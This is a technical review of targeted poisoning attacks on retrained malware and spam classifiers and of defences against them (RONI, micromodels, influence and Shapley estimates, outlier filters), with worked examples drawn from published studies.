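# Defences against targeted poisoning in retrained malware and spam detectors

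## How are malware and spam detectors retrained, and how can an attacker influence the result?

A malware detector is software that sorts files into harmful and harmless ones, and a spam filter does the same for messages. Many now rely on machine learning. Developers gather a large set of files or messages, label each one (malicious or benign, spam or legitimate) and fit a classifier, a statistical model that links features of the input to the label. The features may be the permissions an Android app requests and the system functions it calls, or an email's words, links and sender. Malware, spam and ordinary software all change, so operators retrain the classifier on new examples, many of which come from the public.

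An attacker who places the right samples in the new training data can cause the retrained detector to pass a chosen file or message while still handling nearly everything else correctly. Researchers call this targeted poisoning. Defenders can remove suspect samples before training, check the labels, monitor how the data shift, train in a way that limits the influence of any one sample, or repair a detector that has already been trained on poisoned data.

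### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector sees, or in how features relate to the correct label. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) measured its effect on an Android malware classifier in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They trained the classifier on one year of apps and ran it, unchanged, on newer ones. After six months its F1 score had dropped from 0.99 to 0.76.

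The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that the detector flags. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Malware researchers tend to report F1 rather than accuracy, because most apps are harmless and easy to classify, which keeps accuracy high even when a detector misses many malicious apps. For example, if 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and a detector flags 76 of them along with 24 harmless apps, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.76, but its accuracy is about 95%.

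Drift occurs because malware authors add functions, rework their programs to avoid detection and invent new types, and because the makers of legitimate apps keep releasing updates. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026), a study of phishing detection, describes drift as a change in the joint probability P(x, y) of the features x and the label y. That probability is the product of P(x), how often each combination of features occurs, and P(y|x), how likely a label is given the features. When a new version of Android introduces functions that most new apps call, P(x) changes. When fraudsters copy the wording of genuine parcel notices, P(y|x) changes, because a message with that wording is now more likely to be fraudulent. Both can change at once. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata,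 Jureček and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and notes that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect.

Retraining restores much of the performance a detector loses over time. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven years of Android data, without an attacker trying to influence the retraining. A classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. Monthly updates using 200 newly labelled apps cut that to 14% with the best earlier method and 9% with their own.

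### One retraining cycle

Each retraining cycle starts with collecting new data. Security companies get new files from customers' computers, app stores and sharing platforms. The best-known platform is VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file past many antivirus engines and reports their verdicts. Ordinary users can submit files there, and subscribers can obtain the files and reports (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Weaponizing Ground Truth*). A spam filter learns from the mail itself and from users marking messages as spam or not spam.

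The next step is to select which samples to label, because nobody can label them all. Labelling a new malware sample requires either an expert to take the program apart by hand or a slow run in an isolated test environment, and according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), neither method scales. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated analysts between 50 and 400 apps to label each month, where 50 was about 1% of the month's apps.

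The selected samples then need labels, which researchers usually get by setting a threshold on antivirus verdicts. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) counted an Android app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and left out the apps in between. It also cites a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A detector retrained every month therefore learns partly from provisional labels. The experiments of Chen and colleagues use verdicts collected long afterwards in place of the analyst's judgement, so their results assume better labels than an operator would have at the time.

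Before training, the operator may remove samples that look suspect, which is called sample filtering or data sanitisation. Many research pipelines for drift, including the monthly loop of Chen and colleagues, do not have this step.

Developers can retrain a model from a cold start, by discarding the old model and fitting a new one to all the data, or from a warm start, by continuing to train the old model with the new samples added. Chen and colleagues found that warm starts worked better for their neural networks. Recently labelled samples produce the largest errors at first and so change the model most, which helps it follow the drift. Poisoned samples in the newest batch would presumably also have this larger effect, though the study did not test this.

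Finally, the operator deploys the new version, and the cycle repeats. The deployed model often helps choose or label the samples for the next update, so an error introduced one month can affect what the detector learns the next.

### Where outsiders' samples enter

A drift-adaptive detector is one that its operator updates repeatedly to keep up with drift. Operators can do this in several ways, and each exposes the training data to poisoning differently.

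With periodic retraining, the operator updates the model at fixed intervals using whatever labelled data have come in. An outsider's file enters the training data once someone collects it and an antivirus verdict or a user report labels it. Alternatively, the operator can retrain only when a monitor detects drift. In 400 malware classification experiments, Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared both approaches with never retraining. Retraining only after drift was detected came close to the accuracy of periodic retraining with far fewer updates. The experiments did not include attempts to mislead the monitor.

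In active learning, an algorithm chooses a limited number of new samples for people to label. *Trident* (2026) describes this as the predominant technique against drift in malware detection. The algorithm usually picks the samples about which the current classifier is least certain, because these should teach it the most. An attacker's file must therefore be among the few selected, but the attacker can try to make the file look uncertain. Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker could submit crafted apps that the algorithm selects and analysts label correctly, but that still move the classifier's boundary in the attacker's favour. In 2023 they called defending active learning against poisoning an open problem, both for their own method and for every other method in the literature.

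An attack's size is usually stated as the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker supplied. This can understate the attack when the label budget is small. Suppose a detector starts with the 30,533 apps that Chen and colleagues had for 2012 and adds 50 labelled apps a month. If ten of the first 50 were poisoned, the poisoning rate would be about 0.03%, but those ten apps would make up a fifth of that month's new training data.

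In pseudo-labelling, the detector labels new samples without human help, at least where it is confident, and then trains on those labels. *DroidEvolver*, an Android system, worked this way, and *ADAPT* (2025) is a more recent example for malware. If an outsider submits a file that fools the detector, the file can enter the training data with the wrong label and reinforce the mistake. The detector can also poison itself without an attacker, by training on its own errors.

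### Kinds of poisoning

In targeted poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the next version of a detector passes chosen inputs, while overall accuracy stays nearly unchanged. For example, an attacker who has written a spying program might want it to pass a malware detector that a company retrains every month. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants general damage, either more missed malware of every kind or so many false alarms that users switch the detector off. The company has a fair chance of noticing availability poisoning because the detector's ordinary test scores fall.

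A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning that uses a planted pattern, called the trigger. The detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software and then lets through malicious programs that contain the trigger, including ones the attacker writes later.

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled samples. If the attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs and submits them, an analyst will correctly label them benign, so checking labels does not expose the attack. An attack can be both "backdoor" and "clean-label", because the first term describes its effect on the detector and the second describes the state of the labels. The definition in MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers attacks that change labels and attacks that leave them alone.

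A spammer who wants one advertisement delivered can have many accounts report it as "not spam", which puts wrong labels into the training data. The spammer can instead send harmless newsletters that share some unusual wording with the planned advertisement. Recipients leave the newsletters in their inboxes, so they are correctly labelled as legitimate, and the filter learns to treat the wording as a sign of legitimate mail.

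Yang, Wang and colleagues consider both attackers who want a detector to pass their malware and attackers who want it to block someone else's harmless program, for instance to hurt a competitor.

### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion changes an input to get it past a trained detector, without changing the detector. According to *Trident*, malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise the code until no engine flags it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who hid the names of many reputable websites in a part of the email that Gmail did not display, hoping to influence the filter.

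Poisoning changes the detector. In the attacks that Yang, Wang and colleagues study, the malware that gets through is the unmodified original file, so a defence that looks for signs of tampering in incoming files cannot detect it. Backdoor attacks overlap with evasion because the attacker must not only tamper with the training data but also modify the malware later by adding the trigger. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) used this overlap to compare evasion and poisoning. They added the same computed pattern to malware after training, as evasion, and to benign training samples, as a backdoor trigger. A detector's results against evasion are weak evidence of how it will perform when its training data may have been poisoned.

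### What the attacker knows and controls

The value of a defence depends heavily on its threat model, the set of assumptions it makes about the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot describe theirs in unusual detail. Their attacker can upload files to the platforms from which the victim collects data, and knows 10% of the benign files and 10% of the malware in the victim's first training set. The attacker uses these known files to build a substitute model to practise on. The victim gives every inserted sample its true label, so the attacker is limited to clean-label poisoning. The victim's analysts can inspect a fixed number of new files, 500 in most of the experiments, and they choose those that a drift detector ranks as least like the training data. To succeed, a malicious file must get past the classifier and also avoid being selected for inspection.

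The attacker is also limited in how they can change a file, because it must still work. Adding material to a program is usually safe, but removing it may break the program, so Yang, Lie and Papernot let the attacker raise feature values but never lower them. In one dataset of Windows programs, the attacker could safely change only 17 of 2,381 features. For Android, they allowed additions to any of 16,978 features, with a cap on how many the attacker could change at once. Some of their other choices favour the attacker. They retrain the victim's models once, and every sample in that update is poison, whereas a real update would mix poison with far more ordinary files.

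Yang, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with far less knowledge, who knows nothing about the detector, its features or its training data and can only submit files to antivirus services and read the verdicts. But they drop the assumption that labels are correct, since this attacker manipulates the verdicts that are later used as labels.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. Many published defences rely on a measurable difference between poisoned and clean samples. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poison filtering outside malware, observes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly shrunk such differences without becoming less effective. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it therefore doesn't show how well it resists adaptive ones.

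### What a defence has to achieve

Evaluating a defence requires three measures. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the trained detector misclassifies. Clean accuracy is the detector's performance on data the attacker has not tampered with, which malware papers mostly report as F1. The third is the share of legitimate new samples that the defence discards.

An operator can tell almost nothing about targeted poisoning from clean accuracy alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of eight detectors to make them misclassify 60 chosen programs, half of them malware and half harmless. They added the poison before training and did not test a series of later updates. On average the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets, though the poison for each target made up only 0.06% of the data. The largest average fall in F1 was 0.15 percentage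 points, too small to worry an operator comparing test scores before and after.

Attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers count different things. Yang, Wang and colleagues count individual files that they picked in advance. Yang, Lie and Papernot add their trigger to every malicious file in the original training set, and for their overall rate they count a success only when a file both fools the classifier and escapes the analysts' list.

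The number of discarded samples gets less attention, but drift makes it important. *TraceGuard* describes the general aim as suppressing the attacker's chosen behaviour while preserving as much clean training data as possible. When a detector has to keep up with changing threats, some clean samples matter much more than others. In June 2014 a ransomware family, Mecor, accounted for 47% of the malware that the classifier of Chen and colleagues missed. It missed every Mecor sample, and so did the older type of classifier that they ran for comparison. Their selection method picked out some Mecor samples for labelling, and by July the F1 score had risen from 0.83 to 0.94. The comparison system selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year. This experiment involved no poisoning, but a filter that removed the first examples of a new family as suspicious would leave a detector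 just as unable to recognise that family, even if it discarded only a tiny share of the month's files.

### Why tests must respect time order

Many studies of malware detectors have used cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle their data, divide them into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This suits data that do not change over time, but with malware it lets the classifier train on files newer than those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related files, and after shuffling, nearly every family in the test set has a member in the training set. A deployed detector has to classify files from new families without having trained on any of their members.

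Pendlebury and colleagues compared cross-validation with time-ordered testing on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They used two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. For the time-ordered test, they trained each classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following two years.

| Classifier | F1, shuffled data | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|
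| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

These tests measured a fixed classifier under drift, without retraining or poisoning. They also showed that if the benign apps in a dataset come from different years than the malware, a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. The proportion of malware also affects the score. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the time order but made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the F1 scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. Those scores don't measure how well detection would work on a phone where most apps are harmless.

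Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps from five years and again found losses of up to 50% once they removed the biases. Drift was less pronounced in their case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, so a defence that performs well on a Windows dataset may have had an easier test than one evaluated on Android.

Shuffling data across time can make a poisoning defence look better than it is. A filter needs a model of normal samples. If that model already includes files from next year, next year's legitimate software will resemble it, and the filter will seem to discard very little of that software. Keeping the data in time order also lets researchers follow an attack across updates. Poison added in March may affect the detector in April and have little effect by June, or the error may persist because the detector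 is retrained on its own pseudo-labels. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if they train the detector only once.

### Attempts on deployed systems

There is little public evidence of poisoning against working detectors. The clearest account comes from Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. He reported in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure in this account for the spam that reached inboxes as a result, so it is unclear whether the attackers gained anything. It is also unclear from the account whether they wanted particular messages delivered or a more lenient filter in general.

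Bursztein recommended three precautions. Operators should limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. They should compare each new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic. They should also keep a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content that a new version must classify correctly before release. These measures are well suited to countering mass misreporting but less well suited to countering a narrowly targeted attack, because a single chosen message is unlikely to be in the golden dataset and would barely affect a comparison of overall behaviour.

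The other case concerns VirusTotal. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates it to 2020 and credits the security company McAfee with the discovery. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples uploaded within a short time. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. An unknown person had turned one original file into many variants with a tool that automatically rewrites program code. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as the ransomware.

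MITRE ATLAS lists the case as an incident and states that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. The entry cites no technical report, gives no motive and reports no measurements of any detector before and after the upload. Broken files labelled as ransomware would more plausibly cause false alarms or weaken a model's ability to recognise the family than cause it to miss a chosen program, so the case is weak evidence for targeted poisoning. It is better evidence that outsiders can influence the supply of data, since a stranger uploaded a batch of manufactured files and several vendors labelled them as real ransomware.

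## Can a filter find poison by measuring what each sample does to the model?

A filter can test a sample by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing their errors. The idea is appealing because poison can only work by changing what the model learns. In published experiments, such a filter removed every message in a crude attack on a spam detector's general accuracy, but it missed most poison aimed at a single file or message.

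### Reject On Negative Impact

The best-known method is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The operator starts from a pool of messages with trusted labels and draws two small sets from it, a training set T and a validation set V. A model trained on T classifies the messages in V, and the operator counts the correct answers. The operator then adds the candidate sample q to T, trains again and recounts. Because a single draw could mislead, the operator repeats this with k different draws and takes the average:

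impact(q) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [correct(Tᵢ + q, Vᵢ) − correct(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)]

Here correct(T, V) is the number of messages in V that a model trained on T classifies correctly. The operator chooses a threshold τ in advance and rejects q if its impact falls below −τ.

Suppose that in three draws the models get 46, 45 and 47 of 50 trusted messages right without the candidate, and 39, 40 and 38 right with it. The changes are −7, −5 and −9, so the impact is −7. With a threshold of 5, the operator rejects the candidate. Another candidate that changes the counts by 0, −1 and 0 has an impact of about −0.3 and stays in the training data.

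Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from the words in each email. In their "dictionary" attack, a form of availability poisoning, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of common words. Users correctly label these emails as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, one version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

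The RONI test tried each candidate email with five draws of a 20-message training set and a 50-message validation set. The candidates were 120 ordinary spam messages and emails from seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. RONI identified all the attack emails and flagged none of the ordinary ones. Adding a dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between those numbers separated the two groups.

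Each candidate was one of only 21 training messages, or almost 5% of the data. This is a far larger share than in a real inbox, which makes the effect of poison easier to measure but also increases the effect of harmless messages. Only about half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so training on one ordinary spam message could make the spam detector misclassify roughly one legitimate message in six. Poison has to do more damage than that to be distinguishable from ordinary spam.

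### Why RONI missed focused attacks

Nelson and colleagues also tried a "focused" attack, which is targeted poisoning meant to block one future message. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a customer's filter to discard a competitor's bid sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. An attacker who added 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the target's words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the training messages, but it is 6% of 5,000.) The filter misclassified the target 32% of the time when the attacker sent 100 emails, or 2%, and guessed half the words.

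RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam. The reason lies in how SpamBayes scores words. Before some smoothing, the spam score of a word w is

P(w) = s(w) / [s(w) + h(w)]

where s(w) is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and h(w) is the share of the legitimate mail that does. Suppose an inbox has 2,500 emails of each kind, and the competitor's name appears in ten legitimate ones and no spam. Its score is 0. After 100 attack emails containing the name, the score is about 0.91. A word that the attack does not use, and that appeared equally often in spam and legitimate mail, moves only from 0.50 to 0.49.

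The damage is therefore limited to messages that share the target's vocabulary. If none of the 50 validation messages mentions the competitor, the model classifies them almost exactly as before, and RONI measures no harm. Nelson and colleagues explain it the same way, saying that the attack targets a future email, so its effects may not show up in the existing data.

They describe an organisation that retrains its filter weekly, but in their experiments they trained on shuffled mail and did not follow the filter through successive updates. They also restricted the attacker to messages that users label as spam, so the focused attack blocks wanted mail but does not deliver unwanted mail. They expected that adding messages labelled legitimate would let an attacker get spam into the inbox.

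### Measuring the effect on a known target

If RONI fails because the target is missing from the validation set, one remedy is to add it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces a version that does this, called target-aware RONI or tRONI. The defender must already know which file the detector misclassified and what its correct label is, so tRONI is a tool for investigating a known failure. A company that has never seen the attacker's spying program cannot add it to the validation set.

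The defender draws several small subsets of the training data and keeps only those that yield a model that classifies the target correctly. To test a candidate sample, the defender adds it to each subset, retrains, and checks the target again. If the share of models that now misclassify the target exceeds a threshold, the defender rejects the candidate. The procedure then repeats with a lower threshold, so it removes the most damaging samples first and subtler ones later. The subsets have to be small, or no single sample would affect the result.

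### Models trained on separate time slices

The micromodel method doesn't need a target or a trusted set. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues developed it in *Casting out Demons* (2008) for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else. If the training data contains an attack packet, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal. But most attacks are brief, so a model trained on traffic from another time would still flag the packet.

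The operator divides the training data into time slices and trains one small model, a micromodel, on each. Every micromodel then classifies every packet, and the operator combines the results:

score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Lᵢ(x) is 1 if micromodel i classifies packet x as abnormal and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that micromodel's weight. The weights can be equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The operator removes packets whose score exceeds a limit V and trains the final detector on the rest.

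Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of traffic from three servers, which already contained attacks on web forum software. They built micromodels from three-hour slices of the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 hours and tested on the last 100. Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram missed every attack packet on all three servers. With cleaning, it caught all of them, and its false alarm rate was at most 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, improved less, catching between 61% and 87% of attack packets after cleaning. Nobody had designed these attacks to mislead the training.

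The method depends on attacks being brief. If the micromodels have equal weights and a share p of them has learned an attack packet as normal, the packet gets a score of 1 − p. With V at 0.35, the packet passes the filter when p is at least 0.65, so an attacker has to contaminate roughly two-thirds of the slices. Cretu and colleagues tested the extreme case by inserting one attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%.

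One proposal is for organisations to share models of the traffic they have removed, so that an attacker would have to contaminate many sites at once. Sharing these models would help less with malware, because many companies train on files from the same public platforms and one upload can reach all of them.

The same arithmetic also works against legitimate new software. If a new kind of software appears only in the last ten of 100 slices, up to 90 micromodels may classify it as abnormal, and the filter would discard it. Those samples may be the most useful ones in the batch for a detector that has to keep up with drift.

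### How the methods fared against targeted poison

Suciu and colleagues tested RONI, tRONI and micromodels against a targeted, clean-label attack they had designed to evade such defences. Their Android experiment used a linear classifier and DREBIN's collection of 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They split the apps by class rather than by date, trained the classifier from scratch on the mixture of clean and poisoned apps, and did not update it afterwards. The attacker knew the classifier, its features and its training data, and wanted one chosen malicious app to pass as benign.

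Half of the 1,717 attempts succeeded. They used 77 poisoned apps on average, a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, and the classifier's F1 score stayed at 99% of its former value. Each poisoned app was a harmless app with a few features copied from the target. To check that such apps would keep their benign labels, the researchers built thousands of them and submitted them to VirusTotal. When the original app was still rated benign, so were 89% of the altered versions.

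RONI often did not finish in time, so the comparison covers only the 97 successful attacks where it did. The researchers also adapted it to work without a trusted set, which operators may not have. The table gives the share of attacks that each defence undid, for the malware detector and two other security classifiers. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, and the other which organisations will suffer a data breach.

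| Classifier | Poisoned samples per attack | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 77 | 0% | 15% | Rejected all training data |
| Exploit prediction | 7 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Breach prediction | 18 | Timed out | 20% | 55% |

Some of the better results came with a large drop in classifier performance. On exploit prediction, tRONI reduced the classifier's F1 score to 67% of its original value, and micromodels reduced it to 33% without undoing any attacks. Micromodels did best on breach prediction, where many features are measurements over time and the slices were more balanced, but F1 still fell to 91% of its original value.

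The tRONI column shows that a missing target is only part of the problem. tRONI was given the target and its correct label, yet it undid only 15% of the attacks on the malware detector. It did best where the attacker used seven samples and worst where the attacker used 77, as one would expect if each sample in a large group contributes very little. Three different classifiers are too few to establish the pattern, but Suciu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, attributing tRONI's partial success on exploit prediction to the small number of poisoned samples and the attacker's limited control over the features.

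Lowering the threshold helped RONI and tRONI find more of the poison, but they also rejected more clean samples, and an attacker could respond by giving each poisoned sample a smaller effect.

These results are from 2018 and assume an attacker with complete knowledge. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the Android classifier's features, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded. Suciu and colleagues did not test the defences against these weaker attackers, who would find it harder to predict how much each sample would affect the model.

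### Larger and better-chosen trusted sets

A larger validation set is more likely to contain something resembling the target. Suppose one legitimate message in 10,000 is similar enough to the target to be affected by the poison. A random set of 50 messages has a 0.5% chance of including one, and a set of 5,000 has a 39% chance. But if the poison changes the classification of only that one message, accuracy on 5,000 messages falls by just 0.02 percentage points. Harmless samples can easily cause changes of that size, so the operator couldn't identify the poison from the drop in accuracy.

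Enlarging the validation set requires more labelling but no more training runs. With five draws and 200 new samples, RONI needs five models without any candidate and 1,000 with one, for a total of 1,005 regardless of the set's size. An analyst team that can label 200 apps a month would need more than two years to label 5,000, and by then the oldest ones would poorly represent current software.

The operator could instead add likely targets to the trusted set and check each one separately, so that a single change isn't lost in the average. This also takes 1,005 training runs, plus the work of choosing the targets. It suits attacks meant to block something the operator already has, such as a popular program or messages from an important customer. It is much less useful against an attacker trying to get a new malicious program past the detector, because the operator has no copy of that program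 to add.

Checking many targets also produces false alarms. If a harmless sample has a 1% chance of changing the verdict on any one borderline target, and the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of changing at least one of 100. To avoid these false alarms, the operator would have to require stronger evidence for each target, which would let weak poison through again. Neither Nelson and colleagues nor Suciu and colleagues tested a set of borderline targets, but tRONI is the best case for this approach because it checks only the attacker's actual target.

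### When only the group does damage

Testing samples one at a time can fail even when the defender has the target file. Suppose a detector flags a file when its score is above zero, the target scores 1.00, and each poisoned app lowers that score by 0.02. Fifty such apps bring the score to zero, and the target passes. Adding only one leaves the score at 0.98 and the verdict unchanged, so a test that counts wrong verdicts would miss all fifty. The defender could measure the change in score instead, but a benign app that shares a few features with the target might lower it by just as much.

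The operator can train fewer models by testing samples in groups. If 200 new samples are divided into ten groups of 20, five draws require 55 models instead of the 1,005 needed to test each sample separately. But if 50 of the 200 are poisoned and the groups are random, each group contains about five poisoned samples, which lower the target's score by only 0.10. All ten groups pass the test, and the operator then trains on all 50 poisoned samples together.

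Training with and without the entire batch would show its combined effect and require only ten models. But it would not identify the samples responsible, and if the whole batch were rejected, the detector would lose a month's updates. Splitting the batch in half to narrow the search may leave too little poison in either half to change the verdict. Testing every pair of samples would require 99,505 models and still miss poison that works only in groups of 50. Testing every possible group is infeasible because 200 samples have 2²⁰⁰ subsets.

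Measuring samples in groups works better when the poisoned ones are grouped together, as they may be if samples are grouped by the account that uploaded them. But an attacker can open more accounts and spread the poison across them. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in data markets, where a supplier can raise the measured value of its data by dividing the data among "shell companies". The paper presents a valuation method that resists this manipulation, but it deals with fair payment, not poisoning.

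### Influence estimates and data valuation

Most of the expense in RONI is retraining, and statisticians have long studied how individual data points affect a fitted model. According to Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Cook considered deleting points from a linear regression to find outliers as early as 1977. Influence functions extend this idea by estimating the effect of a deletion without retraining. For a model trained on n samples, removing sample x changes the loss on a target t, a measure of how wrong the model is about t, by approximately

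(1/n) × g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative result means that removing x would make the model more accurate on t.

This estimate goes further than tRONI because it registers small changes that leave the verdict intact, and adding up the estimates gives a rough figure for a group. But it also requires a known target, and the approximation can be poor for large neural networks or large groups. Carreau and colleagues also cite a 2020 measure by Broderick and colleagues, the smallest proportion of a dataset that one must delete to reverse a conclusion. For a malware detector, this would be the smallest set of training files whose removal makes the model flag a known target again. Attackers can use influence too. Suciu and colleagues mention an attack on neural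 networks that alters the training samples with the most influence on the target.

Data valuation takes the group problem more seriously. Its standard tool is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint gain among players. The value of sample i is its average contribution across all subsets S of the other training samples:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [U(S + i) − U(S)]

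U(S) is the performance on trusted data of a model trained on the set of samples S. Suppose three poisoned samples are present and any two are enough to make the detector miss a target. Adding one alone has no effect, and neither does removing one from the full set, because two remain. The Shapley value still assigns each sample a third of the harm, because when samples are added in random order, each of the three is equally likely to be the second poisoned one added, which causes the miss.

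The filter can still detect the harm only if it affects U. If the trusted data do not include the target, every poisoned sample may look harmless. If the target is one of 1,000 trusted files, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by 0.001, and 77 equally responsible samples would each account for a drop of about 0.000013.

Calculating contributions exactly is also impossible at realistic sizes because it means evaluating every subset, as *Secure-CHG* (2026) notes in describing a defence for models that several parties train together. A common shortcut, which *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes, is to add samples in random orders, record how performance changes, and treat the remaining contributions as zero once further samples make a negligible difference. This avoids much of the training, but the changes it ignores are about as small as those that targeted poison causes.

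The values also depend on the choice of trusted data. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, held the training data fixed and added noise to the validation set. The training samples' values moved towards zero in both synthetic and real data. These experiments did not involve malware or spam, but they suggest that a rejection threshold tuned on one trusted set may not suit another.

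A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no influence-based or data-valuation filter tested on a malware or spam detector, but one may exist. Recent research on poisoned malware classifiers has concentrated on other signals. According to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), earlier defences used anomalies in the data, directions that poisoned samples share in feature space, disagreement between predictions, and clustering.

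## Can a filter find poison by looking for unusual samples?

A filter can also score each training sample by how unusual it looks, so that the operator can discard the highest-scoring samples before training. This takes far less computation than RONI, which retrains the model to measure each sample's effect, and it doesn't require a copy of the attacker's target. But it works only if poisoned samples look different from clean ones. In experiments on malware and spam data, such filters removed some conspicuous poison completely but missed most of the poison that resembled ordinary samples.

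### Distance from the centre of a class

The simplest of these methods is the sphere filter, one of five that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe and test. The operator represents each sample as a list of numbers x, computes the average μ_y of all samples with label y, and scores each sample by its distance from that average:

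sphere(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖ = √ Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ_yⱼ)²

The operator then removes a fixed share of each class, for example the 5% with the highest scores.

Suppose a spam filter counts only links and exclamation marks, and the average legitimate email has two links and one exclamation mark. An email labelled legitimate that has five of each is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from the average. The operator removes it if the cutoff is 4, the distance within which 95% of legitimate emails lie. An attacker's email with four links and three exclamation marks is only about 2.8 away, so it stays.

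The sphere filter treats every feature as equally important. The slab filter counts only differences along the line between the two class averages:

slab(x, y) = |(μ_spam − μ_legitimate) · (x − μ_y)|

Suppose the average legitimate message has two links and one exclamation mark, and the average spam message has two links and nine exclamation marks. An email with five of each is 5 away from the legitimate average. Its slab score is 8 × 4 = 32, where 8 is the difference in exclamation marks between the two averages and 4 is the difference between this email and the legitimate average. An email with seven links and one exclamation mark is also 5 away, but its slab score is 0 because the number of links doesn't help to separate spam from legitimate mail. The slab filter therefore concentrates on the differences most likely to mislead a classifier.

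Both averages include the poison, but a small amount cannot move them far. If 3% of a class is poison and lies 4 units from the clean average, the combined average shifts by only 0.12 units.

### Neighbours and training error

A nearest-neighbour filter measures how far each sample is from its k-th closest neighbour and removes the most isolated ones. Koh and colleagues used the fifth-closest. A related filter removes a sample if most of its neighbours have the other label. Neither works well against groups of nearly identical samples with the same label, because the samples in each group are one another's neighbours.

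To apply a loss-based filter, the operator trains a model on all the data, including any poison, and removes the samples with the highest loss. These are the samples whose labels the model fits worst. A single spam message labelled legitimate will usually have a high loss. But if the data contain enough similar poisoned samples, the model will learn to fit them, and their loss will be low.

Some defences against backdoors look for samples whose loss is unusually low early in training, rather than high, because neural networks tend to learn a trigger quickly. An operator who uses a loss-based filter must therefore guess what kind of poison to expect.

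### Spectral signatures, clusters and isolation forests

Researchers developed spectral signatures to find backdoors in image-recognition networks. If many poisoned samples share a trigger, they should all differ from the rest of their class in roughly the same direction. The operator takes a numerical representation r(x) of each sample, subtracts the class average r̄, and finds the direction v along which the samples vary most. The score is

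spectral(x) = [(r(x) − r̄) · v]²

and the operator removes the samples with the highest scores. For a neural network, r(x) usually consists of values from one of its inner layers. For other classifiers, it can be the features themselves.

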